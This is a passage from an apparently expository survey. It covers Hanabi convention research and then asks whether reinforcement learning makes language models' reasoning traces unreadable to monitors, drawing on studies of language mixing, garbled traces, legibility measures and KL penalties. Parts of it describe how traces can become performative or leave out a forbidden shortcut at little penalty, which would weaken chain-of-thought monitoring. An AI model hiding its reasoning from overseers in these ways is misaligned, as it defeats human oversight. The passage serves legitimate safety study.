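Suppose hints have told you that one of your cards is red or blue and is not a 1, and that you know nothing about your other cards. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card is playable only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. In your partner's hand and the discard pile, you can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3. The deck has two copies of each 2, 3 and 4, and one of each 5. The copies you cannot see are:

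- one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one red 5;
- one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5, but no blue 3, since one is in the blue stack and you can see the other.

That makes eight cards, of which three are playable, so the play fails with probability 5/8. If people who play cards in this position succeed much more often than three times in eight, the hint probably meant more to them than its literal content. (When there are hints about the other cards too, the calculation runs over every hand the player could be holding.)

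Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content. A partner who picks one of your cards at random and names its color would meet the last condition. In simulations that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points over about 2 million plays.

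The table shows the results for two-player games.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with an AI partner | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Pairs of rule-based agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
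| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The human data comes from 425 recent games on hanab.live. People there regularly played cards that looked risky and were usually right. If they had instead played the card with the lowest literal risk on the same turns, 15.6 percent of the plays would have failed, three times as many as actually did. Their most striking successes were with cards that no hint had pointed to. Based on literal risk, 68.5 percent of these plays should have failed, but only 22.3 percent did. People playing with AI partners also occasionally played such cards, and 84.3 percent of those plays failed, more than the 72.2 percent predicted. They may have inferred signals that their partners had not sent.

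The off-belief agents, trained without human data, behaved much as their design suggests. Level 1 learned to take hints literally, and its gap was close to zero. Each later level played cards with a higher literal risk, but its failure rate stayed between 2 and 3 percent.

### What people made of three AI partners

The games between people and AI come from a 2017 study with three rule-based partners, none of which had learned from human games. Outer gives hints that tell its partner something new about playable cards. Intentional chooses an action for its partner to take, then gives the hint most likely to lead to it. Full does the same, and also interprets the hints it receives as requests to play or discard.

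People took about the same literal risk with all three partners, between 38 and 41 percent on average, but their plays failed 34.4 percent of the time with Outer, 17.6 percent with Intentional and 14.4 percent with Full. These failure rates were 6.2, 20.2 and 24.1 points below the literal risk. Two of the 228 participants made more than half of the plays, which would be a serious problem for a simple average, but the contrast with Outer also held when Fukushima and colleagues compared each participant's games with different partners.

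This is good evidence for a modest version of the view that cooperation needs no human data. People expect a hint to have a purpose, and an agent that chooses hints for their likely effect meets that expectation without having seen anyone play. Such an agent is still not as easy to work with as another person. People's plays failed almost three times as often with Full as in the human pairs, though the two groups differed in skill and played on different platforms.

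### What the gap can and cannot prove

Fukushima and colleagues argue that if the shuffle is fair and the player uses only the game record, a gap that stays above or below zero over many games proves that the partner's choices carried extra information. It does not prove that the two players shared a convention, or even that the receiving player noticed the information. For example, a partner who prefers to hint playable cards produces a positive gap. In one simulation, a player who always played the hinted card had a gap of +15.5 points with such a partner.

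A gap near zero is also easy to misread. In 81.7 percent of the rule-based pairs' plays, the hints had already made the card certain to succeed, so no information from the partner could have improved the result. Their gap of −0.6 points mostly reflects caution. Opposite effects can also cancel out. When a level 1 agent played with a level 5 partner, its overall gap was about zero, but its plays of unhinted cards failed 19.5 points more often than predicted and its other plays did slightly better.

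A larger gap does not mean better play either. Full had a gap of +16.9 on its own plays and 15.4 percent of them failed, while Intentional and Outer had gaps of zero and almost never failed. The players on hanab.live may also have used information missing from the logs, such as chat or how long a partner took to move. These players belong to a community that teaches its conventions, so ordinary players would probably show a smaller gap.

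### Hints about a different card

Level 5 of off-belief learning reaches +21.7 points, close to the human +26.2, which might suggest that agents can reach human conventions without human games by taking enough steps. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) sorted the plays by situation to see whether people and agents were doing the same things.

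In common situations, the agents' conventions mostly resembled people's. The largest part of level 5's gap comes from playing a card immediately after the partner has named its color. The color doesn't reveal the number, so 41.1 percent of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8 percent did, a gap of 40.3 points. The agents had evidently learned to treat a color hint as "play this". People do the same, and their gap was 40.9 points. Excluding situations where the human gap was larger than the gap at every agent level, the average difference between the human and agent gaps fell from 15.9 points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2, with no clear further improvement at higher levels.

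Most of what remained came from a rare kind of hint, in which the partner points to one card and the player responds by playing a different one. After color hints of this kind, the human gap was +61.3 points, compared with +13.7 for level 5, and people made such plays about nine times as often as level 5 did. In the clearest cases, no hint had touched the card that the person played. The literal prediction was that 69.6 percent of these 193 plays would fail, but 5.7 percent did. The pattern fits the finesse, which the hanab.live community teaches. With only two players, the hinted card and the card to play are in the same hand.

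No level of off-belief learning came close to the human result. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the method itself may be the obstacle, because an agent at each level reads a hint as if the level below had given it, and the lowest level is a random player, whose hint about one card means nothing for another. If so, adding levels would not help. They found the same human advantage in the two-player open games of the 2025 challenge, where the overall gap was +27.6 points. Those games come from the same community, so this finding confirms a habit of its players rather than of people in general.

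Weaker play by the agents does not explain the difference either, since level 5 averaged 24.16 points with itself and the human pairs averaged 18.52. Researchers do not know how many points an agent loses with people by not understanding a finesse, because the agents use such hints too rarely for the effect of removing them to be measured. An experiment on level 5's other conventions shows that the loss is hard to predict from the missing convention alone. Blocking the agents' eight most important kinds of play one at a time lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. When only one was blocked, the agents conveyed much of the same meaning in other ways. When a person uses a finesse with an agent that does not know it, the agent does not compensate in this way.

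Human data does not automatically supply the missing convention either. Fukushima and Puphal also trained imitation policies on human games, and these kept the conventions that people share with the agents but lost those that only people use. An imitation policy learns least about plays it rarely sees, and the two kinds of indirect hint together make up only about 4 percent of human plays. The proxies in the 2025 challenge began as imitation policies and may have the same weakness, so off-belief learning's high score with them may overstate how well it would do with the people they imitate. Penalizing an agent for departing from an imitation policy would push it toward the common habits and could discourage it from learning the rare ones.

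## 2025 to 2026: reasoning text that becomes hard to read

A Hanabi agent trained without human games has no chance to learn people's conventions. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before any reward-based training, so lack of exposure cannot explain why some of them write reasoning that people find hard to follow. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. Developers can monitor traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave, so an unreadable trace removes a safeguard. In 2025 and 2026, researchers investigated how common unreadable traces are and whether the training method causes them.

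### Reward for the answer

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer that a program can check, such as the solution to a math problem with a known result or code that must pass tests. The reward depends on whether the answer passes the check, and the content of the trace does not affect it.

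*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an unusually pure case, the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from a model that had only learned to predict text. It skipped the usual training on worked examples because its researchers thought human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. The model wrote 16 outputs for each problem. An output could earn a reward for a correct answer and an equally weighted reward for placing the reasoning trace and the answer between the right markers.

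The training algorithm subtracts the average reward of the 16 outputs from each output's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If all 16 have the right format and four have the right answer, the correct outputs get about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. The update raises the probability of everything in the four correct outputs, so it reinforces a strange phrase in one of them as much as the calculation that led to the answer. A phrase that has no effect on the answer will turn up about as often in wrong outputs as in right ones, so the updates should roughly cancel out, but the reward doesn't favor ordinary usage over the phrase.

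The algorithm includes a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, for departing from a reference model. However, the researchers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps during the 10,400 steps of training, so the reference could drift along with the model. By contrast, the anchor policy of Diplodocus stayed fixed throughout training.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, and its outputs became much longer. DeepSeek-AI also reports that the outputs were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added examples of conversational reasoning and a reward for staying in one language.

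### A message with one reader

The agents in the 2019 translation game could use "punk" to mean "child" because only one other agent had to understand it. Only the model that writes a reasoning trace has to understand it, because the same model uses the trace to produce the answer. An update that changes how the model uses a word also changes how it reads that word, and the reward does not depend on whether people can follow the trace.

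Training a reasoning model differs from self-play in several ways. The model has no partner to adapt to, so it doesn't need to settle on a shared code by trial and error. A Hanabi hint has to convey something the partner cannot see, but a reasoning model can still see the whole problem when it reads its own trace, so the trace works more like scratch paper than a message. Hints are also scarce in Hanabi, whereas R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) per output, and later 65,536, so it had little to gain from a compressed code.

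The model also starts out fluent in human languages and can solve many problems using ways of reasoning it learned from human text. This should slow drift, but the dialogue agents also started in English and drifted once training with a reward began.

### Mixed languages

Language mixing is the easiest change to count. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave two families of models 500 math problems in English and Chinese. The table shows how many of the Chinese problems led a model to switch languages at least once, not counting mathematical notation.

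| Model | Latest stage of training | Problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Predicting text | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Examples and human feedback | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Verifiable rewards | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Verifiable rewards | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Examples and human feedback | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Verifiable rewards, with a reward for staying in one language | 27.1% |

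In the Qwen family, switching fell after training on examples and human feedback, then rose sharply after training with verifiable rewards. Li and colleagues conclude that training with verifiable rewards triggers it. The DeepSeek family fits this conclusion less well, because R1-Zero switched less often than R1, the reverse of what DeepSeek-AI's account would suggest. Li and colleagues think this may be because they always took the model's most probable next token. The base model that R1-Zero started from switched in 32.2 percent of problems, but its output was so rambling that they disregard the figure. Switches to Chinese on English problems were very rare in all the reasoning models.

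Better evidence comes from versions of another model, Tina-Open-RS1, saved during training. Later versions mixed languages more. Among outputs for the same problem, those that mixed languages did better than those that did not, so the reward favored mixing and the algorithm made it more likely.

Some of the switches have an obvious use. The English word "undefined" is a single token and has one meaning in mathematics, while its Chinese equivalents take two tokens and can be ambiguous. When Li and colleagues forced QwQ-32B-Preview to answer the Chinese problems entirely in Chinese, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction improved its accuracy on questions in the style of the Chinese college entrance examination.

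*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages more on harder tasks, while their final answers tend to stay in the language of the question. We would expect this if training constrains the answer but not the reasoning trace.

Language mixing is a weak sign of unreadable reasoning. Even QwQ-32B-Preview wrote only 4.3 percent of its tokens in the other language, and someone who knows both languages can follow the trace. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) points out that bilingual people also mix languages, so it is unclear whether mixing counts as drift.

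### Garbled passages

Other traces contain text that makes no sense in any language. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reported that this was common in DeepSeek-R1. The model answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded the traces, giving higher scores to less legible ones. The average score was 4.30, and 29.4 percent of the traces scored above 7.

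Much of this turned out to come from a faulty installation of the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on R1 hosted by a different company. The average illegibility score fell to about 2.3, and no trace scored above 5. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3 percent to 28.8 percent. In the original data, 42 of the 60 most illegible traces had led to wrong answers. If the illegible text were a useful private language, one would not expect R1 to do better without it.

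Jose accepted that the hosting problem had contaminated the results and that the paper's evidence does not support some of its claims. He still finds it interesting that the models seemed to make some use of the illegible text. Sullivan and Koller cite his finding that accuracy fell considerably when the illegible parts were removed. Accuracy could fall in this way even if the model would have reasoned better in plain English.

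The evidence about OpenAI's models, by contrast, consists mainly of excerpts. Sullivan and Koller reprint one from an evaluation of GPT-5 by METR, an organization that tests the abilities of advanced AI models. In the middle of what seems to be a programming task, the trace contains fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", separated by stray quotation marks, and then continues with "Now final code steps". Nostalgebraist reports that on hard science questions, traces from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, usually begin in an odd but readable style and soon become unreadable. Such reports don't show how often this happens. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes how hard it is to reproduce the behavior in open models and the limits of using other models to detect it.

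A milder change affects text meant for users. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." In plain English, this means "Only owners can merge." A programmer can work this out, but it takes effort. People have written instructions and translation programs to get rid of the style.

### Two measures of legibility

Outside researchers usually cannot study the full traces of the most capable models, because the companies that sell them show only summaries. Google DeepMind's researchers could read the traces of their own Gemini models. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade traces from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains all the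 reasoning that person would need to reach the answer).

They first checked the grader on traces they had deliberately damaged, for example by encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100 percent to between 0 and 50 percent. They then graded traces from five models on difficult benchmarks. Legibility ranged from 97.3 percent for Qwen3 235B to 99.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and coverage ranged from 95.3 to 99.4 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2 percent for legibility, which agrees with the second run of Jose's experiment.

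This is the strongest evidence that unreadable traces were not the norm among reasoning models in 2025. However, Emmons and colleagues graded only correct answers, because failure on a hard problem can leave a model confused. If unreadable text tends to accompany failure, their sample excludes it. They also warn that models might write illegible text on tasks unlike benchmarks, in ways the grader would miss.

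A trace can be readable and still leave out steps that a less capable reader needs. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this on 84,396 traces from 12 open models. They gave a small model the beginning of a trace, had it finish the problem, and repeated this with longer portions of the trace. The trace's transfer utility is the small model's average accuracy over these portions.

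Models that were better at the tasks tended to write traces with lower transfer utility (a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after allowing for length). The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 on transfer utility. In the Google DeepMind study, the same model scored 99.7 percent for legibility and 96.7 percent for coverage. The results probably differ because its short traces skip steps that a capable reader can fill in but a very small model cannot.

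The pattern has exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy but came first and third in transfer utility. Different companies also trained the 12 models in different ways, so the comparison cannot show what caused the differences. Researchers would need to train the same model in two ways to find the cause.

### Sullivan and Koller's definition of drift

Sullivan and Koller did so, after first working out in theory what each kind of training allows. They describe a model π as a probability distribution over pairs of a trace and an answer, given a prompt x. P is the corresponding distribution for human language. Language drift is then

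LD(π) = E_x[D(P(·|x)‖π(·|x))],

the KL divergence with the human distribution first, averaged over prompts. Nobody can calculate P, but the proofs only require that it exists and stays fixed.

The theorems define training loosely. Reinforcement learning is any series of model versions in which expected reward never falls, and supervised training is any series in which the fit to a fixed distribution of examples never gets worse.

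According to Theorem 1, drift under reinforcement learning has no upper limit. The proof uses a mixture of the starting model and an imagined model that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write for each problem, followed by the best answer. As the imagined model's share gradually increases, the expected reward never falls, because that model always gives the best answer. The probability of every other trace shrinks toward zero, and since people do write those traces, the divergence grows without limit.

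Theorem 2 states that drift under supervised training has a limit. If a model never fits its examples worse than it did at the start, then on average it cannot move further from them than it began, and the examples themselves are a fixed distance from human language. But the limit may be very large. The formula in the proof multiplies by the largest ratio between the probability that people would write some text and its probability among the examples. For traces of hundreds of words this ratio can be extremely large, so the theorem does not show that supervised training keeps drift small.

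The definition also measures something other than readability. Suppose people solve a problem in two equally clear ways, half the time each, and a model uses the first way 999 times in 1,000. Its drift is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.999) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.001) ≈ 2.76.

Another model writes exactly as people do 90% of the time and produces gibberish the other 10%. Its drift is only about ln(1/0.9), or 0.11. The first model is always readable but has 26 times as much drift, because the human distribution comes first in the divergence. The proof of Theorem 1 would also work if the imagined model always wrote the most common human solution, so drift in this sense can be unlimited even when every sentence is readable.

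What remains is the simpler point behind the theorem, that a reward on answers alone places no constraint on the trace. Sullivan and Koller stress that this permits drift but does not cause it. Other research suggests that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. Their hypothesis is that a model drifts when the task requires new behavior. If it only needs to do more reliably what it can already do, which they call behavior sharpening, its language should change little. (They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach, which matters for any attempt to prevent it.)

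### Thirty training runs

To test the hypothesis, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and had previously been trained only to predict text. They trained each model with reinforcement learning on the answers in five runs with different random seeds, and with supervised learning on worked solutions in another five.

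Sullivan and Koller then cut each trace at ten points, from its beginning to nine tenths of the way through. At each point, three small instruction-tuned models guessed the trace's final answer without seeing the problem. The easier the answer was to guess, the more legible they considered the trace. A guess counted if it matched the trace's answer, even if that answer was wrong. To rule out differences in skill as an explanation for the results, they also compared versions of the trace-writing models that solved about the same share of problems.

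They repeated the test with other readers. For example, they gave a trace from one Llama run to the models from the other four Llama runs trained with the same method. This is close to a cross-play test, since a model from one run reads what a model from another run wrote.

In the table, a negative difference means that traces were less legible after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. The differences are areas under a curve over the ten cutting points, so they show direction and relative size but are not percentages.

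| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| After reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| After supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, instruction-trained readers | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same, at equal skill | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility difference, readers from other runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
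| The same, at equal skill | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

The first row counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right. Before training, the models did not stop after answering, and went on to invent and solve new problems. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and only their traces became less legible. This fits the hypothesis, but with only three models, other differences between them could explain the result.

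The drift was mild. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 to groom a dog and gives a 30 percent discount. A Llama model trained on the reward wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100" but still reached the correct answer of $70. This is a small case of semantic drift, like the picture-game speaker that used "tree" for the ground. Another trace contains "2 - 25 = 23" where it should have "25 - 2 = 23". A person can still follow both, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that nothing in these runs is close to being as garbled as the GPT-5 passages. They also had only one dataset that suited all three models and both kinds of training.

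The supervised models learned from written solutions to the same kind of problem, so they may have become easier to read than they were at the start. The reported differences could reflect this improvement, a loss of legibility in the models trained with reinforcement learning, or both. How easily the final answer can be guessed partway through a trace also depends on how early the trace reaches the important calculation. Some of the reinforcement learning traces first repeat the facts of the problem at length, which would make them look less legible at a given point even if they were written in ordinary English.

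### Whether separate runs develop their own language

Llama and Gemma models trained on the reward were worse than the supervised models at reading traces from other runs. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, so a model may be unable to reliably monitor another model with the same training. If so, the problem resembles that of the Hanabi agents that failed with partners from other runs.

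But the evidence for private conventions is less complete than it was in Hanabi, where high self-play scores showed that the strategies worked for the agents that had developed them. Sullivan and Koller's test has no equivalent of a self-play score, because a run never reads its own traces under the same conditions. Traces that confuse every reader would therefore produce the same result as private conventions. Traces from the Llama and Gemma runs were also harder for the instruction-trained readers, which is compatible with both explanations. The supervised runs also had an advantage in reading each other, because they had all learned from the same solutions.

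In a separate check, Sullivan and Koller replaced a model's trace with one of similar length from another problem, and the model became much less likely to give its original answer. This shows that the models used what they wrote, but not whether the words had acquired a private meaning.

Qwen models from different training runs could read each other's reasoning far better after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Reinforcement learning had mostly improved the same existing skill in each run, so little in the training would make them diverge.

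Training can also give the text a second reader. Roytburg and colleagues describe a game that Kirchner and colleagues (2024) set up, in which a weak model learns to reject wrong answers from a stronger, misaligned one. Legibility is judged by how well the weak model does this. Sullivan and Koller describe a 2026 study by Vaduguru and colleagues that trains language models to form new conventions with a partner during a conversation. The models deliberately develop unusual ways of speaking, but the aim is efficient communication with people, which rules out the arbitrary drift that rewarding only answers allows.

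## Whether a penalty toward human language can keep reasoning readable

When training rewards only the answer, it doesn't limit how strange a reasoning trace can become. Diplomacy researchers addressed a similar problem by penalizing agents for departing from a model of human play. Developers of language models already use a penalty of the same form, though for a different reason. Whether it could keep traces readable depends on what it keeps the model close to, how strong it is, and how much it reduces the model's skill.

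### piKL's formula in language-model training

The penalty is a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a separate model learns from people's judgments to score outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that a language model trained on these scores alone may exploit the scoring model's errors. Developers therefore usually penalize it for moving away from a reference model, often the version that came out of supervised training. Training maximizes

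E[r(x, y)] − β D(π‖π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the score of output y for prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty. This is piKL's utility with β in place of λ, so the best policy has the same form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp[r(x, y)/β].

Here y is a whole output, including both the trace and the answer, whereas in piKL it was a single move.

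If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every right output by the same factor, e^(1/β) before normalization. The proportions among the right outputs therefore stay the same as in the reference model. Garbled traces become a larger share of all outputs only if they lead to right answers more often than readable ones do.

Training increases the share of garbled traces more on harder problems. Suppose the reference model writes a garbled trace one time in 10,000 and, to take the worst case, garbled traces always lead to the right answer. If readable traces succeed one time in 100, training with a very small β raises the garbled share to about 1 percent. If they succeed only one time in 100,000, it rises to 91 percent. In this harder case, raising β to 0.2 holds the garbled share to 1.5 percent, but the model then solves the problem only 1.6 percent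 of the time.

The example fits Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis that language drifts when a task requires new behavior. The example also depends on garbled reasoning working better than plain reasoning, and the rerun of DeepSeek-R1 gave little reason to believe that it does.

Real training does not reach the ideal policy. Each update changes the model's behavior on many prompts at once, so a useless habit can spread by accident. Even a small penalty should discourage such habits, but it does little against useful ones. If a model always writes a strange word where the reference would write it one time in 10,000, the divergence grows by ln 10,000, or about 9.2. At β = 0.001, the weight in DeepSeek's training, this costs about 0.009, so a trace could contain roughly 100 such words before the penalty canceled the reward for a right answer. (DeepSeek also rescales its rewards, so this is only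 a rough guide.)

### Where the reference comes from

piKL's anchor policy learned directly from records of human play. A language model's reference is an earlier version of the model, which may already write in ways people find odd. In *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), for example, it is a frozen copy from just before training with verifiable rewards. Such a copy can hold the model's language in place but cannot make it more human.

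Many developers do not keep the reference fixed. In the long training run described in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the penalty helped keep training stable and the outputs varied. But as the run went on, the penalty increasingly dominated training and the updates shrank, so the researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent version of the model. DeepSeek did the same every 400 steps.

Each replacement weakens the anchor. If the model reached the ideal policy before every replacement, its policy after n periods would be proportional to

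π_ref(y | x) exp[n r(x, y)/β],

with the original reference as π_ref. This is what a fixed reference would give with a weight of β/n. R1-Zero's training had 26 such periods, which would reduce a weight of 0.001 to about 0.00004. Any odd habits the model has picked up by accident also become part of the new reference, so later training no longer penalizes them.

Others drop the penalty, arguing that a model naturally moves away from its reference model while it learns to reason. For instance, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) sets the penalty's weight to zero.

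Language models also lack two things that helped in Diplomacy. The first is a partner whose understanding affects the reward. A Diplomacy player who misreads an agent's orders may fail to support it, which loses the agent points, but a person's failure to follow a model's trace has no effect on whether the answer is right. The second is a need to be readable. Sullivan and Koller describe a 2026 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues prompted language models to compress text into a form that people could not read, and models could still use it almost as well as the original.

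The other is a large record of people doing the task. Diplodocus learned from about 46,000 games between people, but there are few written human solutions to problems that most people can't solve. Sullivan and Koller point out that developers most need reinforcement learning for these problems, because they have too few examples for supervised training.

### Theorem 3 and the cost of limiting drift

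Even a good anchor might prevent a model from becoming as capable as it could be. Sullivan and Koller argue that it must. Their Theorem 3 says that for any limit on language drift, some higher limit allows a higher expected reward. Drift is again the KL divergence with the human distribution first. The proof has three steps:

1. The model with the highest possible reward always gives the answer most likely to be right and never gives any other. People sometimes give other answers, so this model's drift is infinite.
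2. Take the best model within some drift limit and mix it with a small share of the perfect one. The mixture earns a higher reward.
3. The first model was the best within the limit, so the mixture must lie outside it. Its drift is still finite, because it gives every output some probability.

It follows that the drift a model needs grows without limit as its reward approaches the maximum. The proof does not show how fast, and Sullivan and Koller say that they have not established this for practical tasks. For a single problem, however, a short calculation gives the answer. If people get the problem right with probability q, a model that gets it right with a higher probability r needs a drift of at least

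q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − r)].

A model with exactly this much drift writes correct and incorrect solutions just as people do, but a larger share of its solutions are correct. If people are right 90 percent of the time and the model 99.9 percent, the minimum drift is 0.37. If people succeed once in a million attempts and the model 90 percent of the time, it is 2.3. For comparison, the model in the previous section that nearly always chose one of two equally clear solutions had a drift of 2.76. The minimum becomes infinite only when the model never makes a mistake.

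None of this requires an unreadable trace. The proof also works for a model that answers without reasoning, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They argue that this still counts as language drift, even if the traces stay the same. On a problem that people usually get wrong, a model that kept writing human traces would write wrong reasoning and then a right answer, so they think the words in the trace must have changed meaning.

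The model could instead write correct reasoning that people rarely produce but can follow, as students follow a proof they could not have found. This counts as drift under the definition but does not harm a reader. Or the model could work out the answer without relying on the trace. The trace would then be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer, but its words would have no private meaning. Their reply is more convincing for problems that people solve only by lucky guesses, because those problems have hardly any correct human reasoning for the model to write more often.

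Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested Theorem 3 in experiments. As supporting evidence, they cite DeepSeek's attempt to keep its model's reasoning in one language.

### Rewards for staying in one language

DeepSeek trained R1 with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The model's language stayed consistent with the reward, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. Scores on the mathematics benchmark were comparable with and without the reward, and scores on the coding benchmark were slightly lower with it.

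The loss was small and appeared on only one of the two benchmarks, so it is weak evidence that readable reasoning lowers performance. The reward also measures only which language the words come from. "Ear illusions", from the garbled GPT-5 trace, would earn the full score because both words are English.

Results from two other small models differ on whether rewarding language consistency reduces accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* cites a model whose language consistency fell to zero when it was rewarded only for accuracy. Adding a reward for consistency restored it without any loss of accuracy. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters that learned to answer questions in several languages. Without the consistency reward, the model was more accurate but answered every question in English, so the reward apparently reduced accuracy. That loss came from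 keeping to the language of the question, since the English answers were already readable to many people.

### Evidence from the games

Results from chess and Go offer some hope that an anchor need not weaken performance. Jacob and colleagues found that search with a mild anchor made a program both stronger and better at predicting human moves than imitation alone. In chess, prediction improved even more for players rated above the ones the programs had learned from. Anchored search therefore changed a program's play in much the same way that people's play changes as they improve. If the same held for reasoning, a model could solve harder problems than its reference and still write like a more skilled person.

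But that comparison was with imitation, and the question for language models is how an anchored model compares with an unanchored one. In chess and Go, programs won more games as researchers weakened the anchor. In Diplomacy and Hanabi, where the other players were models of people or shared the same anchor, anchored agents scored higher than unpenalized agents. A reasoning trace has no other player, so it is closer to chess in this respect, and the anchor would probably reduce performance somewhat. The stability that *Scaling Up RL* reports could make up for part of that loss.

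The rules of chess also fix what each move does, so a program that chooses the moves people choose is playing as people do. A model can choose the words people choose and still use them differently, because the effect of a word in a trace depends on how the model uses it.

### Readable and truthful traces

Lee and colleagues illustrate this problem with an agent that needs to tell another agent about two elephants and a lion. Without any constraint, it might say "floopy globber". With a constraint that rewards only good English, it might say "democracy is a political system", if its partner has learned what that stands for. A constraint that also ties the message to a picture could produce "a pair of elephants and a large feline".

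A KL penalty on a reasoning model is stricter than the good-English constraint because the reference model is also given the problem. It would assign a very low probability to a sentence about democracy in a trace about elephants. The penalty cannot detect a trace that is reasonable for the problem but does not describe how the model reached its answer. Sullivan and Koller call a trace performative if the model writes it after settling on the answer, and such a trace can consist entirely of ordinary sentences.

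The penalty also covers the answer, so it slightly discourages answers that don't follow from the trace. If the reference would give an answer one time in a million after a given trace, the penalty for always giving it there is about 0.014 at β = 0.001, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

Legibility is therefore separate from faithfulness, which means that the model relies on the trace for its answer, though the two often go together in practice. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) tested several ways of training the same model and graded its traces for legibility out of 100, using the method Google DeepMind had used for Gemini. Training only for correct answers lowered the average score by 2.1 points, and training only for faithfulness raised it by 1.5.

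### Which order of the divergence

The order of the distributions in the KL divergence matters a great deal here. Earlier, with the human distribution first, a model that wrote gibberish 10 percent of the time had a drift of 0.11, and the readable model that favored one of two clear solutions had 2.76. With the model first, as in piKL and the usual training penalty, the readable model's divergence is 0.69, and the gibberish-writing model's is 1.75 if people would write such gibberish one time in a billion. This order is much better suited to keeping text readable because it penalizes a model for writing what people would not write.

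It also changes what Theorem 3 implies. With the model first, a model that always gets a problem right needs a divergence of only ln(1/q), where q is again the probability that people get it right. This is 0.11 for a problem people solve 90 percent of the time and 13.8 for one they solve once in a million attempts. A limit on drift above this value does not reduce the reward the model can earn. Hard problems still require more drift than easy ones, but perfect accuracy no longer requires an infinite amount.

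Putting the model first in the divergence does little to stop it from leaving things out. Suppose the reference model takes a forbidden shortcut and mentions it in half of its traces. A model that takes the shortcut just as often but never mentions it adds at most ln 2, or 0.69, to the divergence, which is a penalty of 0.0007 at β = 0.001. If the human or reference distribution came first, the divergence would become very large, because the model never mentions something that the reference often mentions. Mixing supervised updates into the training, as the dialogue researchers did, also penalizes omissions in this way. But there would be no human examples of admitting a shortcut that no person has taken.

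### Training for a reader

Developers could also reward a model for writing text that a reader can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, judged whether they were right. Training went in rounds:

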